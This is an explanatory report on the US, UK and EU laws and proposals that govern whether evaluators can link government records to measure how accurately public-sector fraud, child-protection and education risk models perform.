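Stopping payments can cost people their income, so laws that permit it usually require notice, a check of the facts and a chance to object. Using records only to count outcomes affects nobody directly, so laws tend to give evaluators easier access but set stricter limits on what they may take out, normally only totals with nothing about any one person.

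If the test shows that the agency turned down 70 honest claimants, the evaluators usually can't tell the agency who they are. The agency has to reopen its own cases to find them.

Officials often don't know whether the law allows a particular test. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Transparency, Accountability, and Consent in Evidence Building* (2018) blamed this confusion for American records often being "inaccessible in practice" when the law would allow their use. Officials who are unsure have reason to refuse, since they may lose their jobs for granting an unlawful request but risk nothing by refusing a lawful one.

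### Five American laws

| Law | Records it protects | Could a benefits agency test its model with them? |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Act | Federal agencies' files on individuals | Yes, if the holder has announced a compatible use |
| Section 6103 | Tax returns | Mostly only through totals that the tax authority computes |
| School-records law | Pupils' files | Rarely, though schools can test their own models |
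| Health privacy rules | Patients' files | For approved research, or if the benefit depends on health |
| Evidence Act | Records that a federal statistical agency holds | Yes, but only totals come back |

#### The Privacy Act

The Privacy Act of 1974 binds federal agencies, so it does not cover a county hospital or a state child-protection office. Its matching rules apply when an agency compares its computer files with another body's to check who qualifies for a federal benefit or to recover money. The agencies must first sign a written agreement and publish a notice. They must normally verify a match independently before they cut anyone's payment, a step missing from Robodebt.

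These rules don't apply to an accuracy test. *The Privacy Act of 1974* (Department of Justice, 1974) exempts matches that produce aggregate statistics without personal identifiers, as well as research whose data "may not be used to make decisions" about specific people's rights or benefits.

Even when the matching rules don't apply, the Act forbids an agency to disclose a person's record without written consent unless one of twelve conditions is met. One condition covers statistical research, but the holder must transfer the records in a form that does not identify anyone, and an evaluator can't match such records to claims. Records with encoded names might qualify, though the attacks on such codes make that hard to argue.

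The more practical condition is "routine use", which lets an agency disclose records for a purpose compatible with the one for which it collected them, provided that it gave public notice of that use at least 30 days earlier. An agency whose notice doesn't cover model testing has to publish a new one before it can share records for that purpose. GAO, Congress's audit office, can obtain records for its work under a separate condition.

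Retraining a model is harder to classify than testing one. An agency that trains a new model on the joined file makes no decision about the people in the file, but the model will be used to make decisions about others. The research exemption refers only to decisions about specific individuals. A cautious lawyer would still want the agency to announce retraining as a separate use.

#### Tax returns

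Section 6103 of the tax code forbids the IRS to disclose tax returns except where the code allows it. One exception lets the agencies that run food stamps, Medicaid and similar programmes use income data, but only to work out who is eligible and for how much. A benefits agency may therefore use the figures to decide about a claimant but has no clear right to use them to test its model, which is the reverse of the usual pattern.

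Section 6108 lets the Treasury carry out statistical studies of tax data for anyone who asks, charge a fee and hand over the results in anonymous form. A benefits agency could send a list of claimants showing which ones were flagged and get back the four cells of the confusion matrix. The education department's College Scorecard similarly publishes the typical earnings of former students from totals that the Treasury calculates. But the Treasury may decline a request, and it decides how soon to do the work.

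The IRS, by contrast, can use tax returns to test its own audit selection because such research counts as running the tax system. That is why Elzayn's team could use them.

#### School and health records

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act normally requires a parent's consent before a school discloses a pupil's file. One exception covers studies done for schools, including those that develop or validate predictive tests. Another lets education authorities, or people they appoint, use the files to audit or evaluate education programmes. Wisconsin could therefore test its dropout scores without asking parents for consent.

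The law gives a welfare office less freedom to use education records. The evaluation exception also covers job training and early childhood education, so an office that assigns people to training courses could probably use college records to test its choices if the state's education authority appointed it. A model that looks for benefit fraud fits neither exception because it has nothing to do with education.

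Privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) apply to hospitals, doctors and insurers. A hospital may release records for research without patients' consent if a review board approves. The rules define research as work designed to produce general knowledge, so a published study like the one in Pittsburgh should qualify, but an office's yearly check of its own model may not.

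Hospitals may also give records to bodies that oversee government benefits for which health information is relevant to eligibility. That helps an agency that pays disability benefits, which needs to know whether claimants were really ill, but not a housing office. A hospital can also do the matching itself and release only totals that identify no one. This solves the hospital's legal problem, but the housing office must still have the right to send it a list of flagged children.

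#### The Evidence Act

The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 directs federal agencies to give their records to federal statistical agencies on request, for building evidence, unless another statute forbids it. Anyone who knowingly discloses data these statistical agencies hold under a pledge of confidentiality faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

The Act defines a statistical purpose as describing or analysing groups without identifying the people in them. Any use of the data that affects an identifiable person's rights or benefits is nonstatistical. A benefits agency could therefore give its flags to a statistical agency, which would join them to other records and report precision and recall. The Act suits an accuracy test better than the other four laws do, because it gives the statistical agency the right to request records and strongly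 protects the people in them.

The statistical agency holds the right to request the data, so the benefits agency has to persuade it that the test is worth its time. The Act also leaves section 6103 in place, so it does not give access to tax returns. The planned National Secure Data Service would make it easier to link records across agencies.

### Britain's two powers

Britain wrote the distinction into a single statute, the Digital Economy Act 2017, which contains separate powers for fraud and for research.

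Under the fraud power, listed public bodies may share personal information to prevent, detect or investigate fraud against the public sector, and may act on what they learn about a named person. Under the official code of practice, they should begin with a pilot and measure its results, so a data match can serve as a test as well as a way of catching people. The match yields outcome labels only for the kind of fraud it can detect.

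The research power lets a public body release records once identifying details have been removed. The UK Statistics Authority accredits the researchers, their project and the organisations that process the data, and the project must be in the public interest. DWP could use this power to have an accredited body join its model's flags to another department's records. The power does not cover bodies whose only work is health care or adult social care, so testing a child-protection model against hospital injury records would need another legal route.

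The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 spells out when public bodies and others may reuse personal data for research and statistics. The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 lets DWP require banks to report accounts with signs that a claimant may not be entitled to a benefit, such as savings above the limit.

DWP could therefore learn from the bank reports about incorrect claims that its models never flagged. Parliament granted the power so that DWP could find incorrect payments, and DWP could reasonably argue that testing a model built to find them serves the same purpose. A report is only a lead, because the money in an account may not belong to the claimant.

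### European data protection and the AI Act

Under the purpose limitation principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a body that collects personal data for one purpose may not reuse it for an incompatible one. The regulation treats research and statistics as compatible with the original purpose, subject to safeguards. Its preamble describes statistical results as aggregates that are not used to support decisions about a particular person. European law therefore separates statistical use from decisions about individuals, much as American law does.

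The law is stricter when agencies share records to make decisions about individuals. In the *Bara* case (2015), decided under the GDPR's predecessor, Romania's tax authority had passed self-employed people's incomes to the health insurance fund, which then demanded contributions from them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the authorities could not do this without informing the people concerned.

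Even if a test is compatible with the purpose for which the data were collected, health, ethnicity and other sensitive data need an additional legal ground. That ground often comes from national law, so the same test can be lawful in one EU member state and not in another. The European Health Data Space is meant to reduce these differences for health records.

#### What the AI Act demands of test data

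The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes many public-sector AI systems as high-risk, including those used to assess eligibility for benefits, evaluate pupils or help the police estimate the risk that a person will offend. Article 10 requires the data used to train and test these systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

An agency whose outcome labels come only from flagged cases would struggle to meet Article 10's requirement for representative data, because those cases don't represent all the claims the model will score. Labels from random checks would meet the requirement much better. But Article 10 gives a developer no right to another body's records, and the GDPR continues to apply in full, so permission to obtain them must come from another law.

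The Act does grant one permission, for data needed to detect and correct bias. As adopted, Article 10 let developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this was strictly necessary and anonymous or synthetic data would not do. They had to restrict access to the data, delete them afterwards and not share them with other parties.

The last condition suits a company that tests its own product but is a poor fit for an agency that would need another body's help to find out who belongs to which group. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, extended the permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, which matters to a city like Amsterdam when it wants to check a model it bought.

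The same amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the high-risk duties, which were due to start that August. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as benefits, schooling and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Systems that public authorities already use have until August 2030 to comply, unless their developers change the design significantly. Without such a change, a benefits model that went live in 2025 could run for five years before anyone had to show that its test data were representative.

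### The American duty to test

The United States already imposes a duty of this kind, but only on federal agencies. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21 on government use of AI. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum, and *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* by Friedler and Selbst (2026) traces both to a decade of advocacy by campaigners, academics and industry.

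M-25-21 sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It presumes that AI is high-impact when it decides on benefits, detects fraud against government services, predicts reoffending or assesses patients' risks. Agencies must test such systems before deployment, write an impact assessment, have someone uninvolved in development review it and keep monitoring the results. They had until 3 April 2026 to comply and must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet these requirements.

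The definition of AI excludes systems that follow only rules written by people, so the testing duty would not have applied to Robodebt's averaging or MiDAS's automatic fraud findings even if a federal agency had run them.

#### What an agency without the data must do

An agency needs to know outcomes to meet either of the central duties. Testing must reflect "expected real-world outcomes", and the impact assessment must use "target variables that anticipate real-world outcomes". The second phrase could be read as a warning against poor substitutes for outcomes, but the memorandum does not explain how an agency should tell good substitutes from bad ones.

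An agency that lacks access to the code, model or data must use "alternative test methodologies". OMB gives two examples: send questions to the AI service and look at the answers, or give evaluation data to the vendor and get the results back. Both are useful when a company keeps its model secret, but neither supplies missing outcome labels. An agency that queries a fraud model 10,000 times gets 10,000 scores but still doesn't know which claims were fraudulent, and it can only give the vendor evaluation data it already holds.

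The minimum practices don't mention outcome records kept by another agency, and they don't require random checks. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, requires agencies to write contracts that let them monitor and evaluate the AI they buy, according to National Law Review's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* (2025). Those contracts give agencies access to the vendor's model but not to anyone else's records.

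Death certificates arrive so late that VA could hardly have compared live predictions from the new version of its suicide-risk model with deaths before the April deadline. It could still comply by testing the model on old cases. That is a fair reading of "pre-deployment testing," but it would show little about how well the model works for current patients.

#### Ways out

| Route | Who approves it | Ground | What the public sees |
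|---|---|---|---|
| Finding that a system is not high-impact | An agency official, who notifies the chief AI officer | The output is not a principal basis for a significant decision | A summary with reasons |
| Waiver | The chief AI officer, who must renew it every year | Compliance would raise overall risks or be an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations | A summary with reasons |
| Pilot | The chief AI officer | Limited scale and duration | An entry in the agency's AI inventory |

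An agency could use the first route for a model like DWP's by arguing that the caseworker decides and the model only selects the file. Agencies can make that argument under the memorandum, although a model can be found high-impact even when a person makes the final decision. Outsiders could at least use the published reasons to challenge the argument.

#### Compliance since April 2026

Agencies are now past the deadline, but the reporting rules limit what outsiders can find out. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to answer a multiple-choice question about whether they tested each deployed high-impact system before deployment. The form has no field for precision, recall or any other result. Agencies must describe their evaluation data, so a careful reader may be able to spot a model that an agency tested only on its own staff's verdicts,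 but otherwise can't tell a thorough test from a token one.

Plans written before the deadline were uneven. Langevin (2026) reports in *Who Governs Government AI?* that the Department of Labor and a small agency that supervises offenders in Washington both expected to need no waivers, though the small agency was still developing procedures for reviewing its systems. A department with a large technical staff can predict that with some confidence, but it's hard to see how an agency without working procedures could.

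Agencies' past performance gives little reason for optimism. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required by earlier federal AI rules. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), GAO counted 94 AI requirements on federal agencies and reported that 16 of the 19 agencies that received its 2023 recommendations had not carried them out by July 2025.

Langevin also notes that the Biden version of the memorandum required agencies to look for unequal effects on different groups and reduce them, while the new one asks them to document potential effects on civil rights. An agency can meet the new requirement without measuring any group's error rate.

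### The order against "information silos"

President Trump signed *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos* (White House, 2025) two weeks before M-25-21. The order directs agency heads to give officials chosen by them or by the president full access to unclassified records, so that those officials can find waste, fraud and abuse. It covers both sharing records between agencies and merging them. It also demands "unfettered access" to data from every state programme that receives federal money, and gives the labor secretary all unemployment payment records.

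The order applies only as far as existing law permits. It can override guidance and presidential rules, but the Privacy Act and section 6103 remain in force unless Congress changes them.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos* (2025) presents the order as a way to stop waste and fraud through open data. Some frauds are visible only when someone compares files. For example, a person who claims unemployment benefits in two states at once looks honest in each state's records.

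Critics fear that the government will use merged files to watch people. Marwick and Chen (2025) told a congressional committee in *Data & Society Statement for the Record* that a combined database would let officials target opponents and would attract hackers. They also argued that people give agencies accurate information because they trust that it will stay there. Their claim that the Privacy Act expressly prohibits combining different agencies' data is too strong, because the Act allows it under certain conditions. The dispute is about whether the government has met those conditions.

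#### In court

The clearest ruling so far concerns access that began in January 2025, before the order. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps files on tens of millions of federal employees, retirees and job applicants, opened them to staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk. On 20 October 2026 Judge Denise Cote ruled that OPM had broken the Privacy Act's rules on disclosing records and keeping them secure. OPM has since withdrawn the access and the court has yet to choose a remedy, according to a digital rights group's account, *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (Trujillo, 2026).

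The government said that DOGE needed the employee records to modernise OPM. According to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026), the judge found no credible explanation of why that required personal information. An evaluator who asks for two columns and can explain what they are for has a much stronger case.

The longest fight between the federal government and the states has been over food stamp data. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) demanded personal data on everyone who applied for or received food stamps, and threatened to cut the funds of states that refused. A federal court in California blocked the threatened cuts in October 2025. *AG Campbell secures second order blocking Trump administration*, from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, attributes that ruling partly to the government's stated plan to use the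 data for purposes unrelated to running benefit programs.

USDA tried again that November with a new security protocol. JURIST's *US federal court blocks SNAP funding cuts* reports that Judge Maxine Chesney blocked the agency a second time on 26 February 2026, for 21 states and the District of Columbia. The Massachusetts office explains that USDA may not collect the records until it and the states agree on a protocol. The government separately sued Michigan for its records, and Law360's *Feds' Mich. SNAP Records Fight Paused Pending Calif. Ruling* reports that the judge in that case is waiting for the California court.

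A judge in New York refused to stop the federal Department of Health and Human Services from sharing aid recipients' information with other agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security. According to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*, the charities that sued had not shown irreparable harm.

#### Does the order help evaluators?

It could help in one respect, because matching everybody's records produces outcomes for people whom no model flagged. If the labor department found 1,000 people who had claimed in two states at once, and the states' models had flagged 300 of them, the models' recall for that kind of fraud would be 30%. Nobody would have to investigate a random sample to learn this. The matches would still need checking, because a thief may have used an honest person's number for one of the claims.

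But the order does not mention evaluating programmes or models. It opens records to officials who look for fraud, not to statistical agencies, auditors or researchers, and it does not require anyone to publish an error rate. An agency that uses the merged files only to find more suspects will gain new labels only for the cases it pursues.

States already measure food-stamp errors with monthly random samples, so measuring them doesn't require every recipient's record. USDA's demand for all the records makes sense for finding duplicate claims but would do little to improve the error-rate estimate. The lawsuits over that demand may also make state officials warier of requests from evaluators who only want totals.

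The critics' point about trust matters for evaluation too. If a parent avoids the emergency room because she thinks immigration officers may see the hospital's files, the hospital will have no record of her child's injury. Such gaps would be concentrated among immigrants.

Evaluators could also lose data on race. *Inside Commerce efforts to break data siloes and improve integrity* (Robles, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the government was seeking comments on a proposal to drop race from the census questions, while the Commerce Department, which runs the census, was working to break down its own data silos. The method that exposed the racial gap in tax audits needs census data on race because it estimates race partly from where people live.

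## Which proposals would give evaluators access to outcome data?

The order against information silos opens federal records to officials looking for fraud. Other proposals would open records to people who want to measure outcomes. The largest are the National Secure Data Service in the United States, the European Health Data Space and Britain's National Data Library.

### The National Secure Data Service

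In 2016 Congress set up a bipartisan Commission on Evidence-Based Policymaking to find ways of using government records in research without weakening privacy. Its 2017 report called for a National Secure Data Service, according to *Legislation and Alignment*, by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). The Evidence Act adopted about half of the commission's recommendations but left the data service to an advisory committee. In 2022 Congress authorised a five-year demonstration of the service, limited it to statistical purposes, and put NCSES in charge, the federal agency whose doctorate census was used in the linkage trials.

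The Advisory Committee on Data for Evidence Building's *Year 2 Report* (2022) contains the fullest design, for a data-linking service that the federal government would own and a contractor would run. Evaluators would start with a "data concierge", a staff member who would help them refine the project, find the records and get permission. The service would link records without exposing names, help check the quality of the matches, and keep a history of every dataset and analysis. State and local officials could also request linkages, which matters because states, counties and schools run many of the models.

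Some of these functions would have helped earlier evaluators. Checking the matches might have shown how many hospital visits the Pittsburgh linkage missed, and a stored history would have let Amsterdam recreate its test set.

Four years later, most of the service is not yet available. NCSES's *Demonstration Projects* reports nearly 40 trials, about 60% of them complete. NCSES's *About the NSDS* describes the secure computing environment, where approved users would link records and run joint computations, as a prototype under evaluation. In a July 2026 flyer, the National Secure Data Service (2026) advertises its services as "coming soon", including an AI chatbot trained on government data. A chatbot can help someone find a published statistic, but an evaluator needs the secure environment to link a list of flagged cases to outcome records.

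#### How an evaluator applies today

Evaluators can already apply for some confidential federal data through the Standard Application Process, a single online form for the 16 federal statistical agencies. It opened in December 2022, and its catalogue lists 1,564 datasets. NCSES's *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the average time agencies took to review an application.

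| Type of application | Time limit | Average, 2025 | Average since December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from one agency | 84 days | 53 days | 75 days |
| Data that several agencies must approve | 168 days | 129 days | 115 days |
| Data that also needs outside approval, such as a state's | None | Not given | 196 days |

These are reasonable waits, although the averages can't include undecided applications. The process suits someone who wants to study one agency's survey. A model test needs at least two sets of records, the flags and the outcomes, and only 17 of the 1,191 applications so far went to more than one data-owning agency. NCSES describes some of the linkages applicants have requested as "currently unsupportable".

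The 16 members are statistical agencies, so the catalogue does not include flags such as a benefits office's fraud scores. An evaluator would also have to bring those in under a separate agreement. The process's governing board planned to finish rules in 2026 for letting other agencies join.

In 2025 four of the agencies stopped all or part of the process, mostly for lack of staff. The education statistics agency paused its reviews in March. The IRS's statistical division postponed its yearly application round, and the projects it had approved in 2024 were still on hold at the end of 2025 because a personnel freeze kept it from bringing the researchers in. The Bureau of Labor Statistics closed all but six of its restricted datasets and, with one exception, cancelled the projects that used the others. As a result, an evaluator could not have used the most obvious sources to find out whether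 pupils had graduated or job-seekers had found work.

#### Statutes and reluctant agencies

The service cannot override the statutes that keep records separate. The National Science Foundation (NSF, 2024) told Congress that the law bars even statistical agencies from some of the government's most useful data. It warned that this may limit what the service can link, and that Congress may have to change some statutes.

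GAO's *Expert Views on the Federal Statistical System* (2025) summarises a forum of 29 experts and stakeholders that GAO held in August 2024. One participant described the Census Bureau's effort to collect unemployment insurance earnings records from the states, which requires a separate legal agreement with each state and is unfinished after more than 25 years. Another said that when the bureau asked for food stamp records, some states thought the law allowed them to share the data and others thought the same law prohibited it. The agreements went ahead only after the Department of Agriculture confirmed that they were legal. For some model tests, a clear ruling from the responsible department may help evaluators more than new software would.

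Participation in the demonstration is voluntary, according to PolicyRisk's *National secure data service*, a copy of the statute. An agency that expects an embarrassing result can therefore stay out. The forum's answer was to give data owners something in return. States supplied real-time figures on Covid deaths because they got back analyses they could use. A hospital that supplies injury records to test a county's model gains much less, so a funder may have to pay it for the work.

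One participant doubted that the service would be practical for producing the Census Bureau's regular statistics because of the special rules that govern the bureau's data. That objection matters less for model tests, since an annual test can tolerate delays that a monthly statistic can't.

Participants also disagreed about changing the confidentiality laws. In 2022, GAO recommended that Congress consider letting agencies share demographic data securely so that researchers could study how taxes affect different groups. With such a law, the IRS could measure the racial gap in audits using people's own census answers instead of inferring race from names and addresses. One participant warned of "very significant risks" in changing the laws, because the protections had helped the 2020 census achieve high response rates. If people stopped answering the census for fear that the IRS would see their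 answers, evaluators would have worse data.

#### Fewer people to do the work

The forum took place before the staff cuts of 2025. *2026 Midyear Update* (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026) gives staffing figures for 11 of the 13 principal statistical agencies. All 11 had shrunk since 2024, by 14% to 88%. The education statistics agency went from about 100 people to 12. The National Center for Health Statistics, which runs the National Death Index, lost 18% of its staff. Seven agencies were hiring again by mid-2026, but only six of the 13 had a permanent head.

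Pierson and colleagues report that the Commerce Department has restricted the techniques its statistical agencies may use to keep individuals from being identified in published figures. If the Census Bureau can no longer add noise to a small table, it may have to withhold the table. Evaluators would then lose the error rates for the smallest groups first.

The departments that would have to supply and explain the records have also lost staff. Hart (2026) calculates in *The Federal Evidence Workforce Since the Evidence Act Became Law* that the number of federal employees in evidence-related occupations fell by 16.6% between January 2025 and August 2026, compared with 12.1% for the whole government. This is a rough guide, because it counts everyone in those occupations, whatever they work on. For *State of the Evidence Act in 2026*, Hart, Stefanik and colleagues (2026) checked 24 large agencies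 against five process criteria, such as having a current open data plan and named officials for data, evaluation and statistics. No agency met all five, and 12 of the 72 posts for these officials were vacant.

### The European Health Data Space

The National Secure Data Service depends on agencies volunteering to take part. The European Union has instead passed a law, Regulation 2025/327, that requires hospitals, registries and many other holders of health data to provide records for approved purposes. It came into force in March 2025. Most of its rules on reuse apply from 26 March 2029, and the rules for genetic data and some other categories apply from March 2031.

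Each member state must appoint at least one health data access body. An evaluator would apply to it for a permit, stating the purpose, the records needed and the safeguards. The body normally has three months to decide and can take three more. The evaluator then works on the records in a secure environment and may take out only anonymous results. An evaluator who needs only totals can file a simpler request and receive statistics without seeing any records. That suits a model test, which needs only the four counts in the confusion matrix.

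The permitted purposes include "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms", and the clause explicitly mentions AI systems. But this is allowed only as part of scientific research related to the health or care sectors, and the research must contribute to public health or to the quality and safety of care. Evaluating a hospital's sepsis warning would easily qualify, whereas evaluating a model that looks for benefit fraud would not, even if the benefit depends on illness. A child-protection office could argue that it belongs to the care sector, and access bodies in different countries may well decide differently.

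The regulation also forbids anyone from using the records to make decisions that harm the people in them. A benefits office could not, for example, use the system to find claimants who are healthier than they said.

People can opt out of having their records reused, although member states may make exceptions for certain public purposes. Opt-outs can distort a test. In the earlier example, a model flagged 1,000 of 10,000 children and a hospital treated 600 of the 10,000 for injuries, with 150 in both groups. If 20% of the flagged families and 5% of the others opted out, and their children were hurt as often as other children in the same group, the hospital's file would include about 548 injured children, 120 of them flagged. Measured recall would be 22% instead of the true 25%. Precision would stay at 15% if the evaluator knew which families to leave out, but would fall to 12% if the evaluator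 counted their children as unhurt.

The office would also need another legal basis for sending its flags, because the regulation covers health data and not social workers' files.

### Britain's National Data Library and ADR UK

The Labour Party promised a National Data Library before it won the 2024 election. The library was to bring existing research programmes together and help public services use data. The science department is responsible for it.

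Administrative Data Research UK (ADR UK) provides the best evidence on how such a library might work. A public research council has funded this partnership since 2018 to link government records for research. Accredited researchers analyse the records in a secure environment, with names removed.

ECHILD, a dataset that ADR UK has supported, links the hospital, school and social-care records of children across England. This is close to what an evaluator of a child-protection model would want. But it doesn't include councils' model scores, and researchers can't add them because the records they see have no names. A council would have to send its scores to whoever links the records.

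An interim evaluation of ADR UK found no clear improvement in data access. That is discouraging for the proposed library, because ADR UK already had public money, trained staff and a statute written for this purpose. The statute allows departments to share records but does not require them to, and a new library would not change that. A deadline for departments to answer requests, like the one in the European regulation, would probably help evaluators more than another catalogue.

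### Funding that requires evaluation

Funders can require evaluation of the models they pay for. In 2026 the US government offered grants for predictive analytics in child welfare and tied evaluation to the funding. An executive order of November 2025 had directed the health department to promote such tools, including for matching children with foster carers.

The effect of a condition like this depends on what the grant agreement counts as an evaluation. If the agreement doesn't name an outcome, a county can test its tool against its own decisions to remove children, as Allegheny's designers did at first. A stricter agreement could withhold part of the money until the county signs a data agreement with its local hospitals, and could require the county to publish match rates for each racial group. The county would then have to arrange access to the outcome data before buying the model, while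 it still has some bargaining power with vendors and partners.

The tool's purpose also matters. An agency can judge a tool that matches children with carers by whether the placements last, which its own files record, but it can't use those records to judge a tool that predicts abuse.

Social scientists such as Liu and colleagues argue that agencies should assess a predictive tool as an intervention, by testing whether people do better when officials use it. Economists and statisticians have long evaluated job training and welfare programmes this way, usually by giving the programme to people chosen at random, and the Northampton trial tested a risk score in the same way. A funder could require such a test for every new tool, for instance by having a county introduce it first in randomly chosen offices.

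A trial of this kind avoids many of the problems with selective labels, but it does not supply outcome records, so someone still has to measure whether children were hurt in both sets of offices. Trials are also slow, and a small county may have too few cases to detect anything but a very large effect. Several counties that use the same tool could run one trial together, and a national funder is well placed to arrange this.

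### Pooling records to catch fraud

The rival approach joins records to act on individuals. It includes the Justice Department's National Fraud Detection Center and the order against information silos. This approach has stronger political support than the proposals for evaluators, and its return is more obvious because each match may recover money.

GAO has proposed that the Treasury set standards for the eligibility data in Do Not Pay, a system agencies use to check recipients before paying them. According to MeriTalk, the Treasury bureau that runs federal payments agreed but said it would need clear authority to lead the work. Such standards would help evaluators, because agencies that define income or a household the same way can compare their records without the mismatches that caused problems in the doctorate trial.

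Labels from an enforcement centre can bias an evaluation, because prosecutors choose which cases to take to court. Suppose a centre confirms 1,000 benefit frauds and prosecutors take the 100 largest to court. A benefits agency's model had flagged 60 of those 100, but only 200 of the 1,000. Its recall is 60% on the court cases but 20% on all the confirmed frauds, and counting frauds that nobody has found would lower it further.

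One remedy is for the centre to give a statistical agency the full list of confirmed cases and the matches that turned out to be innocent. That agency could then join the list to the flags and publish each model's recall. The Evidence Act already allows transfers in this direction, but neither agency would gain much from the arrangement, so someone with authority over both would have to require it.

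### Four models and their missing outcomes

Proposals to link records can help only if someone has recorded the outcome. Some outcomes were recorded in Allegheny and Wisconsin, but hardly any were recorded for Universal Credit advances or Amsterdam's welfare applications.

| Model | Missing outcome | What would have supplied it | What would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Credit advances | Fraud among requests that the model scored low | Larger and more thorough random checks, which a funder could require; pooled fraud data would reveal some cases | The National Data Library, because no department has a record of a fraud that nobody noticed |
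| Allegheny | Injuries treated at hospitals other than Pittsburgh's children's hospital | A grant that pays for links to all the region's hospitals, or an American law like the European Health Data Space | The National Secure Data Service as it stands, because hospitals need not take part; no proposal reveals abuse that nobody recorded |
| Wisconsin | What schools did for flagged pupils; whether pupils who left the state graduated | For the help, a grant that requires schools to record it; for the leavers, the National Secure Data Service, if other states joined | Any form of record linkage, in the case of the help, because nobody recorded it systematically |
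| Amsterdam | Whether the applications that the model did not flag were in order | Random checks, which the city could have added to its trial run or a funder could have required | The European Health Data Space, which is limited to health and care; sending code to the city's data, which can use only the labels the city has |
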